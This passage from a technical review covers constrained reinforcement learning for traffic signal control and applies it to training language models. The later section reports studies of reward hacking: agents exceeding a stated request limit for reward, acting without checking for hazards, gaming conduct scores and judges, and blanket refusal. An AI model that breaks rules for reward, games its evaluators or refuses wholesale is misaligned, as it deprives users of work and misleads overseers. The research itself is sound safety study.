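| CFLight, reward version | 8.7 / 2.5 | 20.3 / 5.3 |
| CFLight, loss version | 29.9 / 1.3 | 47.7 / 13.3 |

The headline result is a 93.1% cut in collisions, from 19 to 1.3, by the loss version at the artificial intersection. The paper concludes that traffic efficiency improved at the same time, but in this test delay was seven times as long as with the controller trained on delay alone, and only 1,107 vehicles got through, compared with 1,786. Fewer vehicles mean fewer chances to collide, although collisions per vehicle still fell by almost 90%.

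The reward version is the better compromise. It cut collisions by 87% at the artificial intersection and doubled the delay. Most of that gain came from including collisions in the reward, since the weighted sum without rewinding had already reduced them to 3.5. Rewinding made a larger difference in Cologne, where collisions fell from 20.3 to 5.3, but delay rose by 61%. In networks of three and eight Cologne intersections, the reward version had about half the collisions and a little over twice the delay of a controller trained on delay alone.

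Li and colleagues also trained a controller on safety alone. It had 6.9 collisions in Cologne, and vehicles waited an average of almost 12 minutes. This confirms that a controller can reduce measured risk simply by holding traffic still, which is why a safety cost needs to be paired with a performance reward.

They also tried restricting the left turns by hand. With only protected left turns, traffic in Cologne moved much more slowly, and with only permitted ones, there were many more collisions. All the learned controllers in the table could switch between the two types.

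Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to enforce a limit, but the table shows that it did not reduce collisions in Cologne. SafeLight's action version prevented only 16% of collisions at the artificial intersection in the table, although it had almost eliminated them in the test by Du and colleagues. The two SafeLight tests used different learning algorithms and simulation settings, so the effect of a safety method at one junction is a poor guide to its effect at another.

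### Dresden: braking at the yellow light

When a light turns yellow, a driver may be too close to the stop line to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the junction in time. Traffic engineers call the stretch of road where this happens the *dilemma zone*. A controller that changes phases often and unpredictably puts more drivers in it.

*Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Nousch and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller developed in Dresden for a simulated junction. Trams, buses and cars compete for green there, so two public-transport vehicles may request priority at once. The performance reward combines passenger delay on trams and buses with congestion among cars. The safety cost is 1 if any vehicle within 40 metres of the stop line brakes as hard as it can when the light turns yellow, and 0 otherwise. Forty metres is roughly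 the stopping distance at 50 kilometres per hour.

One network predicts future reward, $Q$, and another predicts future safety cost, $Q_C$. The controller picks the phase with the highest value of

$$Q - \lambda Q_C$$

and training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as in the Lagrangian loop.

Over ten simulated hours, with a new random pattern of demand every six minutes, vehicles made 48 emergency stops under the constrained controller. They made 76, or 58% more, under a controller with the same basic learning algorithm but a hard action mask instead of the multiplier. The constrained controller also had shorter queues and less passenger delay than the other controllers in light and medium traffic, but its performance fluctuated a lot in heavy traffic.

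Zhou and colleagues suggest that masks struggle to satisfy several constraints at once. A simpler explanation is that a mask prevents only what its rules describe, and a legal phase change can still happen while drivers are in the dilemma zone. A mask could instead keep the controller from ending a green while a car is too close to stop, unless the green has reached its maximum length. That would target the emergency stops directly, but nobody tested it here.

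A later journal article on the Dresden controller, *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* (2025), adds minimum and maximum green times and a limit on how often a phase can be skipped. Its abstract reports shorter queues and less passenger delay than with conventional or learned alternatives.

### MAPPO-LCE: fixed and adjusted prices in three cities

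Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, offer one of the few comparisons of an adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty weight on traffic signals. Their method, MAPPO-LCE, controls many intersections at once. Each has eight phases and twelve lights, one for each turn or straight movement, and must follow three rules:

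- **GreenTime:** no light stays green for more than 40 time steps.
- **PhaseSkip:** no phase misses more than 16 phase changes in a row.
- **GreenSkip:** no single light misses more than 4 phase changes in a row.

The safety cost of a rule is the share of lights or phases that break it, averaged over all intersections, and the limit is zero. The rules govern timing and fairness, and Satheesh and Powell did not count crashes or near misses. GreenTime may also be very loose, because the controller acts every ten seconds. If the counter advances once per action, 40 steps allow more than six minutes of green.

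The training program learns separate critics for reward and cost. It also trains a small network, the *cost estimator*, to predict the immediate cost of each action. The usual multiplier update then compares the predicted cost, rather than the measured cost, with the limit. An earlier method updated the multiplier with the average cost advantage, but Satheesh and Powell object that the advantage takes a long time to become accurate. The advantage also has a more basic problem, which a direct estimate of the cost avoids. An action's advantage is measured against the policy's own average, so advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, however often the controller breaks the rules.

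They tested MAPPO-LCE in simulations based on traffic data from Hangzhou (16 intersections), Jinan (12) and New York (48). The reward depends on how many vehicles are moving and how many are waiting. They compared the method with three standard algorithms that subtracted 0.2 times the cost from the reward. *IPPO* trains each intersection's controller independently, *MAPPO* shares one policy and one critic among the controllers, and *QTRAN* learns a joint value for all the controllers' actions. The table shows how MAPPO-LCE compared with each, averaged over the three cities and the three rules applied one at a time.

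| Compared with | Reward | Throughput | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 12.60% higher | 32.85% higher | 14.19% lower |
| IPPO | 10.29% higher | 4.33% higher | 2.66% lower |
| QTRAN | 13.10% higher | 32.73% higher | 16.13% lower |

MAPPO-LCE also broke the rules less often in almost every case. But a higher reward did not always mean better traffic. In Hangzhou under GreenSkip, MAPPO-LCE earned 2.55% more reward than IPPO, but its delay was 17.89% longer and its throughput was 13.73% lower.

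When all three rules applied together, the advantage in reward over IPPO shrank to 0.22%, and IPPO had 2.25% better throughput and 0.58% better delay. But IPPO broke the rules much more often in Jinan and New York, and about as often in Hangzhou. The adjusted multiplier therefore improved compliance with a small loss in performance.

The experiment gives limited evidence on whether adjusting the penalty weight works better than fixing it. The fixed weight was 0.2 for every rule and city, so a tuned weight might have done better. MAPPO's learning rate was also ten times that of MAPPO-LCE. IPPO is the fairer comparison because it had the same learning rate as MAPPO-LCE, and MAPPO-LCE's gains over it in delay and throughput are small. No experiment tested MAPPO-LCE without its cost estimator, so the estimator's contribution is unknown.

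The multiplier may also have stayed low throughout. It starts at 0.01 with a step size of 0.0001, and the cost cannot exceed 1. With one update per episode, as in the published algorithm, about 1,400 episodes could raise it to at most 0.15. That is below the fixed weight of 0.2, although the two are not strictly comparable, because the fixed weight multiplies a cost in the reward and the multiplier applies to a term in the policy update. If the multiplier did stay low, the better compliance probably came more from the separate critics and other training details than from a heavier penalty.

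Rules like these don't need a multiplier, because a mask could enforce them by ending each green at its maximum length and turning on any phase or light that has waited too long. A multiplier is more useful for events that no rule about the lights can prevent, such as the emergency stops in Dresden.

### Emissions, fairness and pedestrians

The same methods work for other harms that a signal can impose on people. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers*, Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) limit unfairness and air pollution, both at a single intersection and across a network. Their method can limit peaks as well as averages. They report good average waiting times within these limits.

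Zhao and colleagues instead included emissions in a weighted sum. They tried nine weights and inspected the traffic each produced to find a good balance between throughput and carbon emissions. The language-model judge made this search unnecessary and reached a similar throughput, but with emissions of about 65 grams per second instead of 60. Neither method enforced a limit on emissions, so neither guaranteed a particular level.

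Poudel and colleagues trained one controller for eight signals on a road in Charlotte, seven of them at pedestrian crossings between junctions. They estimated pedestrian traffic from university Wi-Fi records. At twice the measured demand, the controller cut the average wait from 42.6 seconds under fixed timing to 20.5 seconds for vehicles, and from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians. Both groups gained because the reward took both into account, while the fixed plan did not adjust to demand.

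Some of that gain may have come from smaller safety margins. The fixed plan gives pedestrians 16 seconds at each mid-road crossing. The learned controller can change its choice every ten seconds, with four seconds of yellow, so a slow walker could still be on the road when vehicles get a green light. It also switched phases 284 times per run, compared with 54 for the fixed plan. Given the Dresden results, that many switches could cause a lot of hard braking, but Poudel and colleagues counted conflicts only for crossings without signals.

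The penalty in their reward grows exponentially with queues and waits, which should protect people from very long waits, but the program clips the total at −100,000. At a junction with four incoming roads, ten waiting vehicles and a longest wait of 37 seconds are enough to reach that limit, after which longer waits don't increase the penalty.

### A reward hurdle is not a safety gate

Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OracleTSC*, use a language model as the signal controller, so that it can explain each choice in words. It learned poorly at first because most phase changes had little effect on queues. Around 70% of its actions shortened the queue measure by less than 2.5 vehicles. They therefore subtract a *hurdle* $H$ from the reward:

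$$r = (\text{queue before} - \text{queue after}) - H$$

With $H$ set to 2.5, an action earns a positive reward only if it clearly helps. The share of such actions rose from 30% to over 40% after one simulated hour of training.

The hurdle resembles a reward gate but cannot protect safety, because it subtracts the same amount from every action's score. This changes how fast the controller learns, but not which action scores highest. With a hurdle of 5 seconds, plan C would still rank first among the three timing plans, with a score of 7.

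The method also has a true gate. The language model answers eight times for each traffic situation and receives a bonus for agreement among its answers, but only if the queue falls by more than the hurdle. This keeps training from rewarding agreement on bad answers. A designer could use the same kind of gate for safety by giving the bonus only when no near miss occurs.

With both parts, an 8-billion-parameter model cut average travel time in the Hangzhou simulation from 595 to 147 seconds. The best conventional learned controllers, which give no explanations, achieved about 104 seconds.

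### Simulation results and real streets

In 2022, Müller and Sabatelli wrote that no controller trained by reinforcement learning had been deployed in the field, and they planned to install theirs in Lemgo. All the results described here, up to mid-2026, come from simulation. Alsaqabi lists this as a limitation of a controller that cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed timing. Commercial trials may exist, but these studies do not show how a learned policy affects crashes or near misses at a real junction.

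News reports about "AI signals" often concern systems that don't use reinforcement learning. The label can refer to cameras that recognise vehicles and pass the counts to a conventional controller, software that suggests new timings for an engineer to approve, or adaptive systems that predate deep learning. Poudel and colleagues describe two widely used adaptive systems: SCOOT, which calculates timings from a model of traffic flow, and SCATS, which selects from a library of timing plans. Because none of these systems learns a policy by trial and error, their record on real streets provides little evidence about the safety of learned control.

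A learned controller's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. Alsaqabi's controller cut delay by 34.4% compared with actuated control, a smaller reduction than it achieved over fixed timing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared its controller with carefully optimised actuated control and found savings of 11% to 31%, depending on the traffic movement. The controller used the full eight-phase structure of real US signals, but the test did not include faulty sensors.

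Simple rules can also provide much of the benefit. *MaxPressure* gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. In simulations by Jacob and colleagues, it cut travel time relative to fixed timing by about 90% as much as the best learned controller did in Cologne, and 56% as much in Hangzhou. A city that used such a rule while waiting for better safety evidence would therefore give up less than the headline figures suggest.

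### A recommended design for one intersection

For the intersection with a limit of 5 conflicts an hour, these results support the following choices.

1. **Offer only legal phases.** Keep yellow, all-red and pedestrian clearance in fixed logic that the controller cannot change. Müller and Sabatelli's mask made training more reliable as well as legal. Check the clearance times first, because SafeLight's remaining collisions happened around the yellow light.
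2. **Mask the timing rules.** Enforce minimum green, maximum green and a limit on skipped phases directly. MAPPO-LCE's multiplier reduced violations of such rules but did not rule them out. If the rules ever conflict, a standard phase sequence should take over.
3. **Keep both kinds of left turn.** Let the controller choose between protected and permitted turns, but forbid permitted turns when oncoming traffic is fast. In Cologne, allowing only protected turns slowed traffic badly, and allowing only permitted ones increased collisions.
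4. **Give near misses and hard braking their own cost.** Use a separate critic and an adjusted multiplier, as in Dresden, where this approach led to 48 emergency stops instead of 76. If the limit applies to every hour, charge only for conflicts above 5 and allow a small positive excess, so that the multiplier can fall again.
5. **Limit pedestrian and side-street waits separately.** A low weight on pedestrian waiting let it rise by a third in Lemgo, even though every light was legal.
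6. **Reward delay, and keep the reward active.** The controller trained on safety alone in Cologne made vehicles wait almost 12 minutes.
7. **Train several times and discard any run that breaks a limit.** Then choose the remaining run with the least delay. Five runs with the same mask in Lemgo produced pedestrian waits from 14.8 to 21.5 seconds.
8. **Compare the result with well-tuned actuated control.** Expect a saving closer to 11–31% than to 46%, and expect the safety limits to use up part of it. Removing collisions in the SafeLight test made delay 56% longer than with the controller trained on delay alone.

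## The same constraints in training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Most of the work described here uses GRPO, where the group is several answers to the same prompt. When the reward has several parts, a model can improve one by worsening another, much as a signal controller can shorten delay by allowing more near misses. It can make its answers shorter but less accurate, help with harmful requests, or finish a task by breaking a rule.

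### Shorter answers at the cost of accuracy

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers longer than they need to be. A common remedy adds a brevity score $S$ to the task reward $R$, giving $R + \lambda S$. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this lets the model make up for lost accuracy, because it earns $S$ whether or not the answer is right. After GRPO subtracts the group averages $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$, the reward is

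$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda (S - \mu_S)$$

so brevity has the same weight in a wrong answer as in a right one. If every answer in a group is wrong, only brevity differs between them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. Even a tiny bonus then gives short wrong answers a full-sized advantage. This may be why the task reward fell at every $\lambda$ that Li and colleagues tried.

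Their method, *Group Relative Reward Rescaling*, multiplies instead:

$$R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. A wrong answer with $R = 0$ scores 0 at any length. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

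When $R$ can only be 0 or 1, this is the same as a hard gate that applies a length penalty only to correct answers. If we write the factor as $1 + \lambda P$, where $P$ is a negative number that measures excess length, then under both rules a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores $1 + \lambda P$.

In training for conversation, the reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This reward is continuous, so a hard gate needs a threshold. At every threshold Li and colleagues tested, the gated version earned less task reward than plain GRPO and made answers shorter than before training, while the product matched GRPO's reward. They attribute this to the sudden jump at the threshold, where their gate switches on a penalty, so an answer just above it can score less than one just below. A hard safety gate jumps in the opposite direction,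 so this result is weak evidence against using one.

When rewards are continuous, the product can still favor a shorter answer with a lower task reward. At $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length with a task reward of 0.81 gets a higher total reward than one twice as long with a task reward of 1. In practice, accuracy didn't fall. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 46.9% with answers averaging 8,582 tokens, compared with 44.7% and 12,540 tokens under plain GRPO. Four published models trained mainly for brevity all scored below the starting model's 39.4%, although their training also differed in other ways.

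### Good conduct without correct answers

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that answers questions by searching. The reward was the sum of a correctness score, points for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and doubling the length limit did not prevent it.

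Verma's remedy is a correctness gate:

$$F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

$F$ measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. $B$ is the sum of the conduct points and penalties, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so the model can no longer earn conduct points with wrong answers.

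The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a model that searches fifty times and still answers wrongly is not penalized for the searches. A perfect answer still scores higher than a wrong one unless $B$ is below about −1.4.

The gate works only if $F$ is above zero on a reasonable share of attempts. Otherwise it stays shut, and the model learns nothing about conduct. Verma recommends starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or using easier questions. In the ablations, training with the ungated sum continued but gave worse results, and training that rewarded correctness alone collapsed at around step 600. Verma did not complete the runs that removed individual conduct terms, so the value of each term is uncertain.

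### Refusing for the wrong reason

A language model can avoid harm by refusing every request, just as a signal controller can reduce conflicts by holding all traffic at red. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a safety judge's probability as the reward. This made attacks on the trained models succeed much less often, but all 15 saved versions of one model lost to the starting model on a helpfulness test. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts restored most of the lost helpfulness. Rounding the judge's probability to yes or no weakened the safety effect, presumably because more answers in a group then received the same reward.

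Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, make the model write a short plan before each answer, which the user does not see. The plan labels the request as harmless, a *jailbreak* (an attempt to get round the model's safety training) or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. It also states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

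| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

A safe answer with a wrong plan loses points because it is often a refusal the model would have given to any request, and rewarding it would encourage blanket refusal. In training, about 40% of prompts were harmless, 40% were jailbreaks and 20% sought confidential instructions. A model that called every prompt a jailbreak and refused it would average at most 0.7 points, while one that always planned and answered correctly would average 2 points.

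One weakness of the table is that an unsafe answer scores 0.5 more than a safe one once the model has written a wrong plan. The full reward also includes separate terms for safety and helpfulness, which must outweigh that difference.

| Training of a 3-billion-parameter model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9% | 9.8% |
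| Plan and answer, weighted sum | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan and answer, gated | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The gated version improved both measures, with similar results in three training runs. Some of the gain may come from the extra reward of up to 2 points, which the weighted sum lacked. Jampani and colleagues used the same model-based judge in training and evaluation, so the results could leave out harmful answers that the judge overlooks.

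### Finishing a task by breaking a rule

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that a model can complete within the rules, but where breaking a rule earns more than any strategy that follows the rules. In one task, the model completes computing jobs and is allowed only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the service does not enforce it.

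Shen trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on the task reward alone, and another on the task reward minus 1 point if the model broke a rule at any time during the task. Such a penalty works in principle if it exceeds the difference between the best reward with a violation and the best reward without one. At the intersection, where plan C saves 12 seconds and plan B saves 6, the penalty would have to be more than 6. As with a hard gate, once the model has broken a rule, further violations add no penalty.

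The table gives results from 48 attempts per version under each kind of permission. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more than the best rule-following strategy could have.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Profitable violations, restricted permission | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
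| Work done, restricted permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions achieved the minimum goal in every attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from rule-breaking. When permission was restricted, the task-only version did more real work because it made requests it wasn't allowed to make. The version with the penalty didn't do most of that extra work, but it used the outside service freely when it had permission, so it had learned to follow the limit rather than avoid the service altogether.

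The model can learn to break rules even when most training tasks don't reward it for doing so. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, profitable violations reached 97.9% on the outside-service task after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after task-only training only partly repaired the behaviour, which is a good reason to include it from the start. The effect of the training also carried over to new tasks whose requirements changed partway through, where safe completion was 89.1% with the penalty and 53.1% without.

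### Multipliers that cancel themselves

The Lagrangian loop can also train language models, but its multiplier may not survive GRPO's normalisation. Suppose a safety judge gives an answer to a harmful prompt a probability $p$ of being harmful, and the base reward is $1 - p$. With a penalty of $\lambda p$, the reward becomes

$$1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor $1 + \lambda$, so the multiplier has no effect on these prompts. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports this effect in training a model that reads images and text. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the harm rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for plain GRPO with no limit.

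Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, propose a loop that adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce limits on average toxicity or refusal. Their reward is $-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the safety cost, and they divide by the group's standard deviation, so with a single limit every positive $\lambda$ gives almost the same update. They do not test the safety method experimentally.

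Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the general case with several costs. If the program combines reward and costs before normalising, the effective weight of cost $k$ is

$$\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the cost's standard deviation within the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the combined signal. Changing one multiplier changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and so alters the weight of every other term.

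Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each cost separately, as in GDPO, and then combine them using the multipliers. Normalising discards the size of a fixed penalty, but a multiplier can compensate by rising until violations fall to the limit. In a simulated grid with lava and a limited battery, this method trained more steadily than combining the reward and costs before normalising. They also report better compliance in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to robots controlled by models that take in images and instructions.

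### Acting without checking

Some harm comes from ordinary requests. For example, a model asked to free up disk space may delete files the user still needs. Checking first would prevent this, but it takes a little extra effort every time. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which roughly 10% of episodes contain a hidden hazard.

Suppose that a hazard is present 10% of the time, and that acting directly earns 1 without a hazard and −0.5 with one, while checking first always earns 0.8. Acting directly averages $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, so training on the average reward favours it. Increasing the loss from 0.5 to 2 would give checking first the higher average, but GRPO's normalisation could still favour acting directly, as it did with the shortcut and its 1,000-point penalty. In groups with four attempts of each kind, acting directly would keep an average advantage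 of about +0.5 however large the penalty. When Dong and colleagues multiplied all negative rewards by 8, their three models still caused harm in 94% to 96% of episodes with a hazard.

Their method gives the worst outcomes more weight, much as conditional value at risk does. It replaces the average with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log E\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

where a negative $\beta$ makes low rewards count exponentially more. With $\beta = -2$, acting directly in the example is worth only 0.47, so checking is better.

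The training program applies this weighting after normalising rewards within the group. If one attempt in a group of eight causes severe harm, its advantage is about −6.9 instead of −2.6, and the others get about +1.0 instead of +0.4. However, if no hazard appears and only one attempt checks, that attempt has the lowest reward and also gets −6.9. Dong and colleagues include a hazard in 40% of training episodes and reweight the results to match the real rate. This probably helps, because the chance that seven direct attempts all avoid a hazard falls from 48% to 3%.

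The table shows how often each model caused harm when a hazard was present in their own benchmark.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with multiplier | Tail weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |

Plain GRPO made every model less safe, while tail weighting made every model safer than it was before training. Models trained with tail weighting completed hazard-free tasks at rates within five points of GRPO's. Harm rates remained very high, although on a second benchmark Qwen3-8B asked permission in almost every episode and caused no harm.

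The multiplier barely helped here, even with the method of Girgis and colleagues. A limit on average harm is easy to set too loosely for such tasks. If hazards occur in 10% of episodes, a model that never checks already meets a limit of 10%.

### When another model measures safety

A traffic simulator can count collisions exactly, but another model often judges whether a language model's responses are safe, and it can be wrong. Han shows that if the judge's average score exceeds the true violation rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles holds the true rate at the limit minus $b$.

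Han set two limits of 10%, one on help with harmful requests and one on refusals of harmless requests. The judge ranked answers well but overestimated the refusal rate on harmless prompts, at 18% when the true rate was 2%. To meet the limit by the judge's measure, the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on the refusal limit therefore kept rising, which discouraged refusals and made the limit on harm harder to meet.

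To correct this, Han used about 200 labelled answers per question to convert the judge's scores into realistic rates. Han used the corrected scores to set the penalties and multipliers but kept the raw scores for the base reward, because the correction gives many slightly different answers the same value. The harm rate on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs, was 8.9% without a limit, 7.6% with the uncorrected judge and 4.8% with the corrected one. Refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 harmless test prompts.

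The same correction applies to roadside sensors. If a near-miss detector misses 2 conflicts an hour, a limit of 5 an hour allows 7. Most other lessons from physical controllers carry over to language models because they follow from the reward formula. A weighted sum allows safety to be traded for performance, a gate that never opens gives the model no signal to learn from, and normalisation can cancel a penalty. Late penalties are less of a problem for language models, since GRPO usually gives the whole answer one reward without discounting.

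Action masks only partly carry over to language models. No one can list every harmful sentence in advance, so a mask cannot make a model's text safe. But when a model acts through software tools, the tools can block forbidden actions. In Shen's task, the outside service could reject requests above the limit, so the model could not gain by exceeding it.

A judge also differs from a physical sensor because the model generates every word the judge evaluates, so training can find harmful answers that the judge rates as safe. Correcting the judge's average on earlier answers does not prevent this if the model's answers later change. Han therefore fitted the correction to answers from throughout a training run and used a different model to measure the final harm rate.

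## Testing whether a controller still makes the trade

A controller can finish training within its limit either because the constraint works or because breaking the limit would never have improved performance in the situations it met. The steps below distinguish these two cases. Those that need the least computation come first, so that a designer can find most faults before running thousands of hours of simulation.

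### Step 1: Report performance and safety separately

The designer should record delay and conflicts for every run and never add them together. Two of Satheesh and Powell's signal controllers earned almost the same reward, although one broke the timing rules far more often in two of the three cities.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods and one unconstrained method on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The limit on safety cost was 25 per episode. The table covers five of the methods. A method wins when it earns the highest reward of those that stayed within the limit.

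| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O (raises a penalty after violations) | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (restricts each policy update) | 6 | 83% |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| No constraint | 2 | 12% |

P3O has the most wins but breaks the limit on more than a quarter of the tasks. A designer who cannot accept that would choose the ordinary multiplier. A single combined score would hide this choice.

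Final results also leave out any harm done while the controller was learning. Two methods can end with the same reward and cost after very different amounts of violation, so Tomilin and colleagues also calculate

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\, 0\big)\, dt$$

where $d$ is the limit, $C(t)$ is the policy's cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A signal controller that averages 10 conflicts an hour for the first fifth of training and 5 afterwards scores $0.2 \times 5/5 = 0.2$. Costs below the limit count as zero, so a cautious spell later cannot offset the early excess.

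This measure changes the ranking. On the easiest level, P3O learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation on almost every task where any method broke the limit. The two multiplier methods finished close together, but the PID version violated the limit less during training on every task where either of them broke it. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, three of the four methods measured this way broke the limit during training but met it at the end. Violations during training matter a great deal if the controller will keep training on a real street, but not much if all training takes place in simulation.

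### Step 2: Raise the performance weight

Next, the designer multiplies the reward for saved delay by 2, then by 4, and retrains the controller each time. If the constraint works, the number of conflicts per hour should stay the same. The table gives the long-run conflicts per hour for the three timing plans, assuming that conflicts are counted exactly and that the constraint limits their average.

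| Method | Weight × 1 | Weight × 2 | Weight × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 1.5 per conflict | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty of 3 per conflict above 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Hard gate at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adjusted multiplier, limit of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty on excess conflicts passes when the weight is doubled but fails when it is quadrupled, so the sweep should go well beyond any change in traffic the designer expects. The multiplier passes because it rises with the weight, from 1 to 2 to 4. Canales and colleagues ran a similar sweep on their excavator, and the error grew much faster without the gate.

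The designer can also move the limit and see whether the safety cost changes with it. Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with the ordinary multiplier, and the cost adapted to each. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested the *constrained decision transformer*, which takes a target cost as an input, on eight navigation tasks. Its actual cost barely changed with the target and exceeded the budget at every target they tried, even when the target was a fifth of the budget. A designer who tested only one target might have thought the overrun came from choosing the wrong target.

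### Step 3: Remove the constraint and retrain

The version without the constraint should have the same settings, traffic and length of training. If it also stays within the limit, the experiment has not tested the constraint. This happened on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level in *CRAX*, where the unconstrained method finished below the limit of 25.

If safety cost does rise without the constraint, the designer still has to check that the constrained controller works as intended. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with an ordinary multiplier, then added signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Images that matched descriptions of good driving earned a bonus, while matches to descriptions of danger were used in the multiplier update. A gate scaled the bonus by how clearly CLIP's scores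 favoured one kind of description over the other. They defined a catastrophe as an episode with more than four times the permitted safety cost.

| Driving setting | Catastrophes, multiplier only | Catastrophes, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement on the hard setting has a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no safety cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it, which suggests that some cars were just doing less. Excluding those episodes halves the improvement, with catastrophe rates of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it. This adjustment is rough because some of the excluded episodes may reflect sensible caution. Still, the remaining 6-point difference is smaller than the 8-point difference between two sets trained separately with the same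 method.

The experiment also could not show which part of the method helped, because the comparison version lacked both the bonus and its gate. In separate checks, the gate typically let through 90% to 98% of the bonus, so it filtered out little. The multiplier is unlikely to be the part that helped. Each update used scores averaged over the episodes in a batch of 20,000 steps, which would remove the timing of even a perfect warning signal, so the multiplier could not respond to a single car cutting in.

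The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In a racing simulator, the CLIP method had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with closely matching settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. Neither comparison is strong evidence about safety, because no car completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 episodes. Across the methods, average cost correlated at 0.98 with distance driven, so the cars that looked safest were mostly the ones that drove least.

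The test also needs several training runs of each version. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% interval around a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three runs per version, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so an exact one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, however clear the difference. Results also depend on tuning. On one task, changing one general learning setting raised the reward of three *CRAX* methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above the previous leader.

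### Step 4: Break the results down

An average can improve while results get worse for some people, hours or places. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a controller rewarded for reducing total delay beat actuated control on most movements in one test, but delay rose slightly for two left turns used by only 60 vehicles an hour each.

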